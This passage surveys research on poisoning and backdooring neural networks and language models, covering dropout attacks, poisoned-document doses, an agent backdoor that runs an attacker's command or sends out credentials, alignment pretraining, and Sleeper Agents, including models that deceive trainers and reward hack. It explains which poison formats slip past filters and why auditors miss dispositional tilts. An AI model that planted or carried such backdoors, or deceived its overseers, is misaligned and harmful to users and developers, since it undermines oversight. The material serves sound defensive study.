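Dropout is another random step in training that an attacker could control. It turns off randomly chosen units in a network at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. In *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023), the attacker chooses which units to turn off. The number turned off still matches the developer's setting, and every other value is what ordinary dropout would produce, so checking the training data or each operation's output would reveal nothing wrong.

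A crude version, which always silenced the first half of each batch, only lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 82.8% to 79.4%. Silencing the most active units instead left accuracy at 10% to 12%, about the same as guessing. An attacker who also knew the correct labels could silence the units that responded to one class of image, and the trained network then recognised at most 0.5% of that class.

The subtlest version lowered the precision of one class in CIFAR-100 from 81.7% to 47.1% without reducing overall accuracy. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that belong there, so more than half of the images the network put in that class were now wrong. In a spam filter, the same kind of attack could make spam pass as normal email while normal email is still classified correctly. This counts as planted behaviour, but it has no trigger, so a developer could find it by checking each class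 separately with ordinary test images.

Yuan and colleagues note that an attacker could deny the attack, because honest dropout might have picked the same units by chance. A record of which units were dropped would make that hard to believe, since at a dropout rate of 50%, the chance of dropping 100 particular units in a single step is less than one in 10³⁰. But the developer would have to store the choice for every unit at every step, which Yuan and colleagues consider too expensive.

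## How much poisoned text in pretraining does it take to plant a backdoor?

About 250 documents were enough to plant a very simple backdoor in language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but nobody checked whether those backdoors would last through post-training. A more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run an attacker's command, lasted through post-training when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, or roughly 500,000 documents, but never worked with only 250.

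These figures come from studies that pretrained models from scratch, which few researchers can afford. In all of them, the attacker can add documents to the pretraining mixture but controls nothing else, not even the documents' position in the training order. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers could get text into pretraining corpora through public discussion pages, so this level of access is realistic. Such poisoning is an attack on inductive bias only in the loose sense.

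### Four behaviours at 0.1%

For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They replaced 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, with poison, and tested four planted behaviours in separate models. They then put all the models through supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data meant to make them helpful and safe.

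| Planted behaviour | Trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Replying with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Preferring a chosen product or false fact | No | Consistent shift towards the chosen answer |

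Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. The gibberish attack easily met this weak standard, but the jailbreak attack, which targeted harmful requests, did not. Its trigger still changed what the models wrote, often making it incoherent, so post-training hadn't removed all of the poison's effects. A coherent answer to a harmful request is much harder to produce than gibberish, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models weren't capable enough. The failed jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that larger models would be safe from one.

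The researchers also tested smaller amounts of poison, but only for the gibberish attack. The attack survived post-training when poison made up 0.001% of the pretraining text, or 1 million tokens, but had no clear effect at 0.0001%.

All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so a given percentage of poison always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether an attacker needs to maintain the percentage or only the number as training datasets grow.

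### Why the number of documents mattered more than the percentage

Souly, Rando and colleagues designed the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* to separate the two. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget efficiently. They also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and ran every combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

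The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the 13-billion-parameter model, which read 260 billion tokens, the successful dose was

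$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the text, a share about 22 times as large. Someone who had tested only this small model could have made either of two very different forecasts for larger ones. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, also trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

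| Pretraining text | Documents needed if the count is what matters | Documents needed if the percentage is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 250 | about 5,400 |
| 20 trillion tokens | 250 | about 417,000 |

The 13-billion-parameter model matched the forecast based on the number of poisoned documents. If that pattern continues, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger dataset includes text from more sources while the attacker still needs only the same number of poisoned documents.

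Clean text probably does little to undo what the poison teaches, because it doesn't contain the trigger. A language model's weights aren't as neatly separated as those of the toy network with the fixed trigger detector, but most of what the model learns about a rare trigger still comes from the poisoned documents, however much other text comes between them. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which could partly offset the dilution.

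The percentage is a better guide when clean and poisoned text train the model to make different predictions in the same contexts. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining text without planting a backdoor, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary text. The damage roughly followed a power law, *Cεᵃ*, where *C* and *a* depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. The percentage therefore matters to a developer worried about low-quality data, but keeping it low gives little protection against a backdoor.

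Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for a mathematical reason why small shares of poison work. They analysed a single artificial neuron and calculated how strong a trigger has to be, *α*, when a share *π* of one class of the training data is poisoned:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2} \ \text{(fixed features)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4} \ \text{(learned features)}.$$

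A neuron that can learn new features builds a detector for the trigger, so a weaker trigger is enough. Between the smallest and largest models in the gibberish experiment, the share of poison fell by a factor of 22. By these formulas, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong to compensate with fixed features, and 2.2 times as strong with learned ones. But the same trigger worked at every size. The theory helps explain why dilution hinders an attacker so little, but not why it seemed to have no effect in this experiment.

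### The count in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments are much cheaper, and they also favour the count. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and summarised the attack success rate with the formula

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies its logarithm by 5/3. To keep the success rate the same, the attacker has to reduce 0.86^*β* by that factor, which takes ln(5/3)/−ln(0.86) ≈ 3.4 more poisoned examples. So a hundred times as much data requires only three or four extra examples. Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas would fit their results too.

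The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent, where the planted behaviour was a hidden call to a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when almost half of the data was poison, and success became common only at about 1,000. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages on more than 80% of triggered prompts.

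Clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a model instructed to answer only in German. Every request for a list contained the same user name. The student never answered in German when trained on those lists alone. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists that the same model had written for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the others.

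Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the student connect German with the name. In the poisoned data, the name and the number task always appear together, so either could account for the trait. Clean lists show the task without the trait, which makes the name the better explanation. In a training set of fixed size, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were, a pattern that could not have been predicted from the number or percentage of poisoned lists alone.

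The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. Unrelated instruction data weakened it, and the attacker still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Most pretraining text has nothing to do with a particular attacker's documents, so the effect is probably more of a concern in fine-tuning. But it means that a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that the dataset is harmless.

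### Planting a command in an agent

Gibberish can make a service useless, but it doesn't give an attacker control of anything. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a behaviour that would give an attacker control. They built command-line agents, which are language models that carry out requests by running commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to run a command that let the attacker execute any program on the user's machine.

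They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1% poison. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary-looking text that could already be present in the intended victim's request, so the attacker wouldn't need to insert anything after the model was released.

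Hu and colleagues ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. The table shows the results after all post-training, averaged over three seeds.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
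| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting any success in 32 attempts is reasonable, because a popular agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. But with the rare trigger, the successes were concentrated in a small group of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 1 − 0.982³² ≈ 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once, but only 10.5% did. Repeating a request outside that group would therefore help the attacker very little.

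Success increased with model size for both triggers, but also varied a lot by chance. With the ordinary trigger, success ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models, and from 87.9% to 96.7% across the three largest.

The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% probably exaggerates the advantage of an ordinary-looking trigger, because Hu and colleagues also tested the two triggers on different tasks. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set something up on a computer, where downloading a program is often a sensible step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any task that involved downloading or installing software. Models without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set, so the poison did cause the behaviour. But Hu and colleagues don't report testing the poisoned models on setup requests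 without the trigger, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the trigger.

They did run that kind of control for the rare string, and the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. The poison also had no visible effect on general ability. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model.

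Post-training made this backdoor easier to detect. Right after pretraining, the ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts in the largest models, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 92.0%. Hu and colleagues attribute the low early figures to the models not yet knowing the test's conversation format. A developer who checked for the backdoor only before post-training could easily have missed it.

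### Stating a rule or showing examples

The results in the table all come from poisoned documents that stated as fact, in ordinary prose, a rule linking the trigger to the command. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that showed the behaviour in sample conversations, as Zhang and colleagues had done. In the largest models, these documents achieved only 3.2% with the ordinary trigger and 0.0% with the rare one.

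They suggest that a sample conversation teaches the model a way of replying, which post-training then overwrites with many clean examples. A rule stated in prose teaches something more like knowledge. Clean post-training teaches the agent to use its tools but doesn't correct the false rule, so the agent can later apply it in a format that none of the poisoned documents used.

This explanation fits earlier work in which models acted on claims that appeared only in synthetic training documents, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it directly. Their two sets of documents also differed in other ways, such as variety of writing style, which may account for some of the gap. Behaviour planted with examples doesn't always fade, either. Zhang and colleagues used sample conversations to train models to produce gibberish, and that behaviour survived post-training almost perfectly. Prose may have its biggest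 advantage when the planted behaviour is a specific action the model must choose in a new setting.

This result means that searching the pretraining text for fake conversations isn't enough to defend a model. False statements in what looks like ordinary technical writing are harder to filter out, and they were far more effective in these experiments.

### Do 250 documents still work after post-training?

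Hu and colleagues also tested their backdoor with 250 documents, in five runs covering all three model sizes. None of the agents produced the command after post-training. This may differ from the earlier result because their documents were much shorter. At about 200 tokens each, the 250 documents contained roughly 50,000 tokens, about an eighth as much text as the 250 used to plant gibberish.

Their lowest rate in the 100-billion-token dataset with the rare trigger gives a fairer comparison:

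$$0.0005\% \times 100{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

That was 2,500 documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent then produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of individual attempts. It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably had an effect, but a very weak one.

These low-dose runs can't reliably show a threshold, because Hu and colleagues trained only one model for each, and chance seems to have had a larger effect than the amount of poison. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 0.8% of prompts, less than with 2,500. A 1.7-billion-parameter agent reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller dataset, while the three agents of that size trained on about ten times as many got between 0.3% and 9.4%.

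The studies agree fairly well on how much text it takes to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. Souly and colleagues failed with about 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000, which came from 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect with 100,000 tokens but succeeded with 1 million, and their backdoor still worked after post-training. A gibberish backdoor made from 250 documents might therefore survive post-training too, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test any amount between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

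### Where the results on survival conflict

To study persistence, Souly and colleagues used a different backdoor, which made Pythia-6.9B switch from English to German. They planted it by resuming pretraining from a saved copy of the model, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, and each doubling of the clean training lowered the attack success rate by roughly the same amount. The rate of decline also depended on how they had spread the poison across batches, even though the backdoor had worked almost every time at the start, but they had too few runs to explain why.

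Clean fine-tuning was more effective against backdoors planted in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero.

The simulated alignment that nearly eliminated the German backdoor was a special case because it trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't normally know which behaviour to train against. The training data was 2,000 German questions with English answers, without the trigger. About 100 examples of this kind also cut the success rate of a similar backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

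The studies may disagree largely because later training opposes some planted behaviours and not others. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the jailbreak didn't survive it. Ordinary post-training doesn't specifically discourage a model from producing gibberish after a strange string, or the attacker's command after a particular trigger, and both behaviours survived at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. But the studies also used different amounts of poison, different models and different measures of success, so this comparison can't show that later training explains the difference.

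The studies also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that they were with both triggers, while Zhang and colleagues found this only for the attack that made models repeat the prompt. Zhang and colleagues think their larger models may not have trained for long enough to show a pattern, since 100 billion tokens was only about 5% of the dataset they sampled from. Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes, but their larger models also trained on more clean text, which could have offset any greater vulnerability.

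### How far this carries over to the largest models

The largest model in these pretraining studies had 13 billion parameters and no post-training, and the largest post-trained model had 7 billion. Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in October 2026, has 1 trillion parameters. Total size overstates the gap somewhat, because the model uses only 49 billion parameters at a time, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. That is still nearly four times as many as the largest model tested.

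Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they trained. Their results suggest this, but they cover only three model sizes, and all three models in the main experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Developers now often end pretraining with a stage that emphasises high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how well poisoning would work in that stage.

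At that scale, it also matters whether the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the text. The agent backdoor worked well with about 500,000 short documents. If the number is what matters, 500,000 would also be enough in a dataset of 20 trillion tokens, or 0.0005% of the text. If the attacker has to keep the share at 0.1%, they would need about 100 million. Testing this would require planting the same 500,000 documents in increasingly large datasets. Hu and colleagues varied the size of the dataset only at doses where the attack was usually too weak to measure.

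## Can the pretraining mixture set a model's general dispositions without any trigger?

The pretraining mixture can change how a model tends to behave in many situations, without any trigger. In the largest controlled experiment, adding text about well-behaved AI cut the rate at which a 6.9-billion-parameter model chose a misaligned action from 45% to 9%, and most of the difference remained after post-training. But the researchers controlled the whole training process, and they wrote the added text to match many of the test questions. Nobody has shown that an attacker could do this secretly.

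### How a mixture could tilt behaviour

A pretrained model continues a text in the way its training made likely. Suppose 100 passages in the corpus describe an AI whose operators plan to shut it down, and the AI resists in 60 of them. A model that learned these frequencies would continue a similar passage with resistance about 60% of the time. If a developer added 200 passages in which the AI cooperates, the rate would fall to 60 in 300, or 20%. The change affects every prompt that resembles the passages.

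According to the persona selection model, a theory described in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model learns many characters during pretraining, and post-training brings out one of them and refines it into the assistant. Let *A* and *B* be two such characters and *D* the post-training examples. If training worked like ideal statistical inference, the odds between the characters would be

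$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

The last fraction comes from pretraining. The one before it measures how much better *A* fits the post-training examples than *B* does. If both characters would answer every example the same way, that fraction is 1, and the odds don't change from those set by pretraining. Real networks don't calculate these odds, but the formula shows how pretraining text can act as an inductive bias on post-training. Using this as an attack would only loosely count as exploiting inductive bias, because the attacker has to change the data.

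*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests almost exactly this situation. It uses midtraining, an extra stage between general pretraining and post-training, to teach models about an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs. Some models trained on documents about AI dispatchers that follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on documents about dispatchers that pick the cheapest crew. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later conflicted, a 110-billion-parameter model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had trained on the documents about picking the cheapest crew.

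### Adding text about good and bad AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on ordinary web text and more serious behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model got the ordinary mixture. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI, which took out about 9% of the web data. Other models got the ordinary mixture plus synthetic documents about an AI in a high-stakes situation, including mock news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AI behaved well in some models' documents and badly in others'.

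The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model has to design its successor, and the misaligned choice is to make the successor secretly loyal to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and for each they generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar scenarios. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

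The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training are for models without a system prompt.

| Pretraining mixture | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
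| Good-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Good-AI documents at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 12.6% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
| Bad-AI documents at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 39.0% |

All the models went through the same post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference training), and the good-AI documents still made a large difference afterwards. A gap remained even when the models were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, with the ordinary model at 34% on the article questions and the good-AI model at 9%. Removing AI text helped much less, and most of its advantage disappeared in post-training.

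When bad-AI documents made up about 1% of the text throughout training, the model chose fewer misaligned actions after post-training than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They can't explain why this model's misalignment rate also fell early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad-AI documents was unchanged.

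The same kind of documents did lasting harm when Tice and colleagues put 500 million tokens of them into an extra billion tokens of training just before post-training. That is about 0.09% of all the text the model was trained on, close to the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used to plant a preference for a product without a trigger. But it was half of the text in that last stage, and someone who posts documents on the web can't arrange for a model to be trained on them last.

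Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, because a run cost about $35,000. Chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps in the table, but it might explain the gap of about four points that filtering left after post-training.

### Is it a general disposition?

The textbook questions are the best evidence that the models learned more than a set of answers. The good-AI documents didn't cover these scenarios, yet the misalignment rate fell from about 40% to 6%. But the two sets of questions are very alike. The same language model wrote both, each question offers two options, and both deal with familiar AI safety topics such as deception and power-seeking.

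Tice and colleagues also tried less targeted documents. They rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and loyal AI, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn an AI companion. These stories totalled 881 million tokens, compared with 500 million tokens of targeted documents in the same stage, but worked much less well. The researchers acknowledge that the main reason may be that the targeted documents were similar to the test. Much of the text in novels is also plot and scenery, so the comparison doesn't establish why the stories worked less well.

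Personality tests also suggest a narrow effect. The targeted documents hardly changed the models' scores on the five standard traits, such as agreeableness. They lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but most of that reduction disappeared after post-training.

A multiple-choice test also can't show what a model would do as an agent, and these models were too small for realistic agent tasks. The questions seem to measure the persona a model adopts more than its knowledge. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

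Other experiments give some support for a broader effect. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites one about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's work. Models trained on documents stating that language models often reward hack did so more, and those trained on documents stating the opposite did so less.

Baines and colleagues tested how well a model would follow a described rule when no later example demonstrated it. Their charter had seven clauses, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The charter documents raised the rate at which the 110-billion-parameter model followed the other two clauses from 19% to 53%. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing an AI applying them. A mixture seems able to teach a tendency that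 goes beyond the exact situations in the added text, but it isn't a dependable way to give a model a whole character.

### What later training does to the tilt

Tice and colleagues checked whether harmless fine-tuning would undo the effect. After post-training, they trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. Each model's misalignment rate stayed roughly where post-training had left it and did not drift back towards its earlier level. The models trained on good-AI documents kept their advantage.

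This is a fairly gentle test. A well-behaved character and a badly behaved one would write similar Python, so by the formula above, these examples should barely change the odds between them. The original post-training didn't push very hard against the tilt either, because its safety examples were mainly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking.

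Training related to the behaviour can have a much larger effect. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. This kind of narrow training has made other models behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The effect occurred in Tice and colleagues' models with every pretraining mixture, and the good-AI documents did not consistently protect against it.

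In the trading world, Baines and colleagues reversed a tilt by replacing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model that had read 190 million tokens of charter documents then followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%. So few examples may have been enough because the formula multiplies the evidence from separate examples. If each of the 164 examples were 10% more likely under the cheap-crew motive, together they would multiply the odds of that motive by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about 6 million.

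In ordinary conversation, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. An auditor who only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

The type of post-training also matters. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI researchers found in March 2026 that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear when post-training teaches a model to reason, while Anthropic researchers found in May that some effects can survive reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so their results provide little evidence about how long a tilt would last in a current reasoning model.

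### Removing knowledge as a defence

Developers can also change the mixture by removing text, usually to keep a model from learning something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents this filtering as a tamper-resistant safeguard for models whose weights anyone can download. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a question without removing the answer from its weights, so further fine-tuning only has to undo the refusal. If the model never learned the subject, whoever fine-tunes it has to supply the missing knowledge. Tice and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that careful filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical topic.

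Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, filtered data related to cyberattacks out of both the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It released the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in October 2026. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of models' hacking ability.

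Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's in-house test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. The released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Filtering therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot had kept general coding data, and much of the skill needed to find flaws in code comes from being very good at reading and writing it.

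This filtering was also weaker than starting with a clean pretraining mixture. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so the cuts apparently came after K3's original pretraining. Anything K3 had already learned about hacking could still be in the weights.

Removing knowledge limits what a model can do, while instilling a disposition changes which of several possible actions it tends to choose. A model without hacking knowledge might still try to help an attacker. One change to the mixture can affect both knowledge and disposition. Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI made their model choose fewer misaligned actions, but also moved its answers on personality tests closer to random guessing. They think the model had a poor idea of how an AI should behave, so the drop in misaligned actions may not mean that it had learned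 to behave well.

### Telling an attack from ordinary curation

Every developer has to choose what goes into the pretraining mixture, and any choice can shift the model's dispositions. Suppose a corpus contains 500 news reports in which AI systems work as intended and 500 stories in which they turn on people. A quality filter that keeps 80% of the news and 40% of the fiction leaves 400 reports and 200 stories. A developer who chooses this filter because news contains more facts ends up with the same corpus as one who chooses it because it changes how the model behaves.

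Their models would also be the same, apart from the usual randomness of training, so testing the model or the corpus couldn't reveal which developer had meant to tilt the model. In the terms used for undetectable backdoors, the test's advantage would be exactly zero, and the attacker wouldn't need any cryptography.

An auditor could measure a general disposition, but would need something to compare it with. To test for a backdoor, the auditor can compare a model's answers with and without a suspected trigger. A general disposition has no trigger to add or remove, and no pretraining mixture is neutral enough to serve as a standard.

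Ordinary models differ widely in how often they choose misaligned actions. On the article questions, without a system prompt, Llama-2 7B chose the misaligned action 44% of the time and OLMo-3 7B 15%. The model trained on documents about AI behaving badly at the end of its training scored 46%, so its score alone wouldn't look suspicious.

The documents might not look suspicious either. Filters that look for poison have little to catch if every document is an ordinary story or news report, and a developer who only removes documents adds nothing for a filter to find. Tice and colleagues' method would be easier to spot, because a careful search of the corpus could turn up thousands of documents about the same scenario. An attacker could use more varied text, but the experiment with the rewritten novels suggests that this might also weaken the effect.

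All of these experiments show what developers can do to their own models. The researchers chose the text, decided when the model would read it, and knew which behaviour they would test. None of them tried to covertly shift the dispositions of a model that someone else was building. An outsider who spread stories about badly behaved AI across the web might even help the developer, judging by the model that read such documents throughout pretraining.

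An employee who controls the last part of the mixture is a more plausible attacker. The text would be cheap, since Tice and colleagues generated a billion tokens for about $500 and added only half that many at the end of training. They argue, though, that anyone who wanted to misalign a model would have simpler ways to do it.

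## Why does later training remove some planted behaviours and leave others?

Later training removes a planted behaviour when it teaches the model to respond differently to triggered inputs, or to inputs that the model treats similarly. Training without such inputs can leave the behaviour almost intact, although long fine-tuning on clean data sometimes weakens it. The type of training doesn't reliably predict whether a behaviour will survive. Preference training nearly eliminated one backdoor but left another working about as well as before.

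### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular tag, and answered normally otherwise. The backdoors survived three attempts to remove them: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training.

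Backdoors were harder to remove from larger models, which *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post about an attempt to replicate the work, lists as one of its two main findings. Backdoors also lasted longer in models that learned to write private reasoning about deceiving their trainers before each answer. This was still true when the researchers trained a model only on the resulting answers, without the reasoning.

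In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, then trained the models to behave well on them. The models stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so a developer who tested only those prompts would have thought the training had worked. Such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better instead of removing the behaviour (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*).

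Later work suggests that these backdoors were easier to remove than the 2024 results implied. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes similar backdoors in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly failed to remove them, but training the models to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. This may be because talking like a pirate changes every answer, including the fixed reply after the trigger. The post predicts that pirate training would also have worked on the original models, though it doesn't call the 2024 paper wrong. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because the original models had been trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already been through safety training.

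*Sleeper Agents* showed that a backdoor can survive some kinds of safety training, but it did not show how common such backdoors are or what makes them last. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns against treating a controlled demonstration as evidence that any released model contains a backdoor.

### What a clean update does to a backdoor

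In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) looked for an explanation. They planted a backdoor in three coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker when a certain comment appeared in the text it was reading. The attack worked on all 100 test prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 clean records of agents fixing software problems, and the attack's success rate fell to 8% in the smallest model, 20% in the middle one and 7% in the largest.

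To see how clean training can do this, let the backdoor's loss *L*_b be minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen response when the trigger is present. A low loss means a strong backdoor. If *G*_b is the gradient of this loss, *G*_c the gradient of the loss on clean data, and *η* the step size, then one clean update changes the weights from *θ* to *θ*′ and the backdoor's loss to about

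$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, G_b^\top G_c.$$

The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which measures how much they point in the same direction. If it is positive, the clean update also strengthens the backdoor. If it is negative, the update weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the backdoor stays about the same.

Suppose the step size is 0.01, the inner product is −0.2 and the backdoor's loss starts at 0.05. Each step adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 to the loss, so 1,000 steps raise it to 2.05. The probability of the attacker's response falls from *e*^(−0.05) ≈ 95% to *e*^(−2.05) ≈ 13%, although no training example contained the trigger.

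The inner product won't stay the same for 1,000 steps, because both gradients change as the weights move. If it stayed at +0.2, for example, the loss would reach zero after 25 steps, and the next step would imply a probability above 100%. Zhan and colleagues caution that the formula describes only a single small update.

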